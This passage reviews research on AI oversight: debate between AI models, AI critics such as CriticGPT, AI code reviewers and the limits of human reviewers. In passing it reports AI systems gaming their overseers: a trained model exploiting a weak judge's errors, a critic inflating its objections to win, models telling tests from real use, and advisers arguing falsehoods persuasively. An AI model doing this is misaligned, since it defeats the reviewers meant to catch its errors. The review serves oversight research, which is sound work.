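*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that seemed to disagree. Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judges, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested judges who had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate didn't consistently beat asking those judges directly. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments therefore probably came from the debaters' quotations rather than their arguments. A fact-checker who already has the right crime table may gain little from hearing two AIs argue about it.

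*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to fact-checking. In it, 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease. They gave a first answer, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds. The AIs had relevant sources to cite.

| What judges heard | Right before | Right after |
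|---|---|---|
| A debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| One adviser arguing for the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for the false answer | 61% | 37% |

(The last two rows combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.) About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds after hearing an adviser argue against it.

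The comparison favours debate partly because the adviser was wrong so often. If people reacted the same way to a better adviser, they would judge more accurately than they did with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, and they would do better still by always agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than a leading model that chose its own answer did.

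Besides average accuracy, a developer may worry that a model is usually honest but will argue for a falsehood on the few questions that matter most. On those questions, judges are right 37% of the time if they hear only the model, and 70% of the time if a second debater argues against it honestly and well. But each session lasted about 11 minutes, more than thirty times the twenty seconds a live reviewer may have.

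Carro and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technological subjects such as the history of supersonic airliners. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single adviser. The debate group started below chance, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had only about 90 people and the other group about 80, too few to rule out luck as the cause of the final nine-point gap.

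Combining several judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers after the debates and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 65% of the time. In a separate condition, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked to one another and 62% afterwards. A developer who can afford several raters should probably collect their votes before letting them talk.

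### AI critics

A critic has a simpler job than a debater because it only has to point out what is wrong with an answer. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to code written by ChatGPT.

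For "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described each one, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did CriticGPT, a model trained for the task. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints.

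Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did, but they didn't clearly catch more bugs than CriticGPT alone. In fact-checking terms, the AI raised the catch rate and the person mainly reduced false alarms. Reducing false alarms can matter just as much as raising the catch rate for whether a review does at least as much good as harm.

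CriticGPT also examined answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the criticism lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from CriticGPT selecting suspicious answers, and some people may have believed a false criticism, but the first contractors evidently missed many problems.

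OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some catches to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that cries wolf. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh each comment roughly as follows:

benefit = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment about a possible bug takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another fifteen, and catching a real bug saves an hour. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 27% chance of being right. If the bug would take only ten minutes to fix later, the chance has to exceed 80%.

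Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on code written entirely by AI. These figures are a rough guide to accuracy, since a developer can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one, often with help from the same AI. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computing power, its detection of known bugs fell more in AI-written code than in human-written code. An AI reviewer under time pressure may therefore be weakest on the work of other AIs, although this test covered only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found.

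### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a judge that is itself an AI. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. Compared with hearing only the proposer, this raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.)

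The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and only if the judge checked the objection instead of just repeating it. In one of the pairings without a gain, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who had a written explanation likewise opened fewer documents.

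Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read the later rebuttals gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. If this holds for people, a hurried reviewer could get most of the benefit of a debate from one good objection. But the judges were AIs, and in code and puzzles the judge already has everything needed to test an objection. In fact-checking, an objection that a newer crime table exists is useful only if the reviewer can open the table.

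A critic can also help during training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge approved its answer. The judge's approval kept rising after the model's accuracy began to fall, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors. In another version, they added a critic that was trained with a reward for getting the judge to reject the answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

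The steadier accuracy is probably more valuable than the two extra points, since a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. The limit also prevented it from explaining some errors properly.

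### Would AI checkers do better alone?

The first argument for leaving people out is that they are less accurate than the AI. In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models were right on 85% to 93% of the questions before reading any debate, while people were right on 58% after reading one. Xu and colleagues' raters were also far less accurate than the AI, and adding them improved the result by less than half a point.

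More time may not be enough for reviewers to catch an AI's errors. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about twenty minutes. Their final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, they were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer. Half of them also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4, which didn't help. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

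However, these averages come from questions the AI could mostly answer. An overseer matters most when the AI is wrong, and other AIs may then be wrong too. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small AI judges came from accepting a wrong answer, the same error that hurried people are prone to. Letting AI judges talk to one another can make this worse. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of one model, a judge that was right but outnumbered switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while one that was wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. With different models on the panel, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Mixing models therefore seems to help, but it can't correct an error that all of them share.

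People are worth keeping as reviewers if their errors differ from the AI's. Xu and colleagues add that somebody has to judge whether an AI's behaviour matches what people want, especially in unfamiliar situations, and an AI can't always infer this. But a person who defers to the AI no longer provides an independent check. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. That strategy can't improve on the model's own answers once the model knows everything its overseer knows.

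This is a strong objection to having a person approve every claim, but a weaker one to having people audit a sample, compare the AI checkers with one another and decide which to trust. Those jobs allow more time per case and don't require the person to be more accurate than the AI on average. But the experiments described here hardly test people in those jobs.

### Which lessons carry over

Showing evidence before the verdict should help in other kinds of oversight, at least when the evidence exists and the person can understand it. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer before doing their research, and many took a lack of contrary evidence as a sign that the AI was right. An independent critic or search tool should choose the evidence, because the AI being overseen can leave out whatever counts against its claims. The critic or tool should also have access to more than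 the AI's own summary. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the changed lines.

Like newsrooms, developers can also choose what to review. McAleese and colleagues found more problems per review when they started with the answers whose criticisms had the highest predicted quality. Developers can also use a judge's own confidence to choose. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 75% of the time when they stated at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of judgements reached that threshold, so most would still have needed another review. If a model has learned to sound sure, choosing what to review by the model's own confidence may miss its worst errors, so a random sample is more important here than in a newsroom.

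Planted errors still work well when people cannot check the claims themselves, because a person can put a bug in a correct program without being able to find the bugs in one that nobody understands. But they are an imperfect substitute for natural errors. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues planted were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs in their comparison, which other people had already caught. An AI reviewer might also catch planted errors and still be careless with ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A newsroom can hide a wrong verdict among real ones much more easily than a developer can disguise a test from a model that has seen many tests.

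Delay helps a fact-checker because new evidence arrives. A software developer can use the time to run tests or release a change to a few users first, and Shah and colleagues list staged release among the protections against AI mistakes. Waiting alone doesn't help with a question that no later event will settle, and Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers during their twenty minutes of research. The volume of AI work also limits how much of it people can hold back. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. At one minute each, people would need over 1,600 hours a day, or more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. In a talk, Trębacz calls the point at which AI writes code faster than people can verify it the "oh no zone". Developers in that position could hold only those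 actions that are hard to undo for human review, such as deleting data or changing who has access to it.
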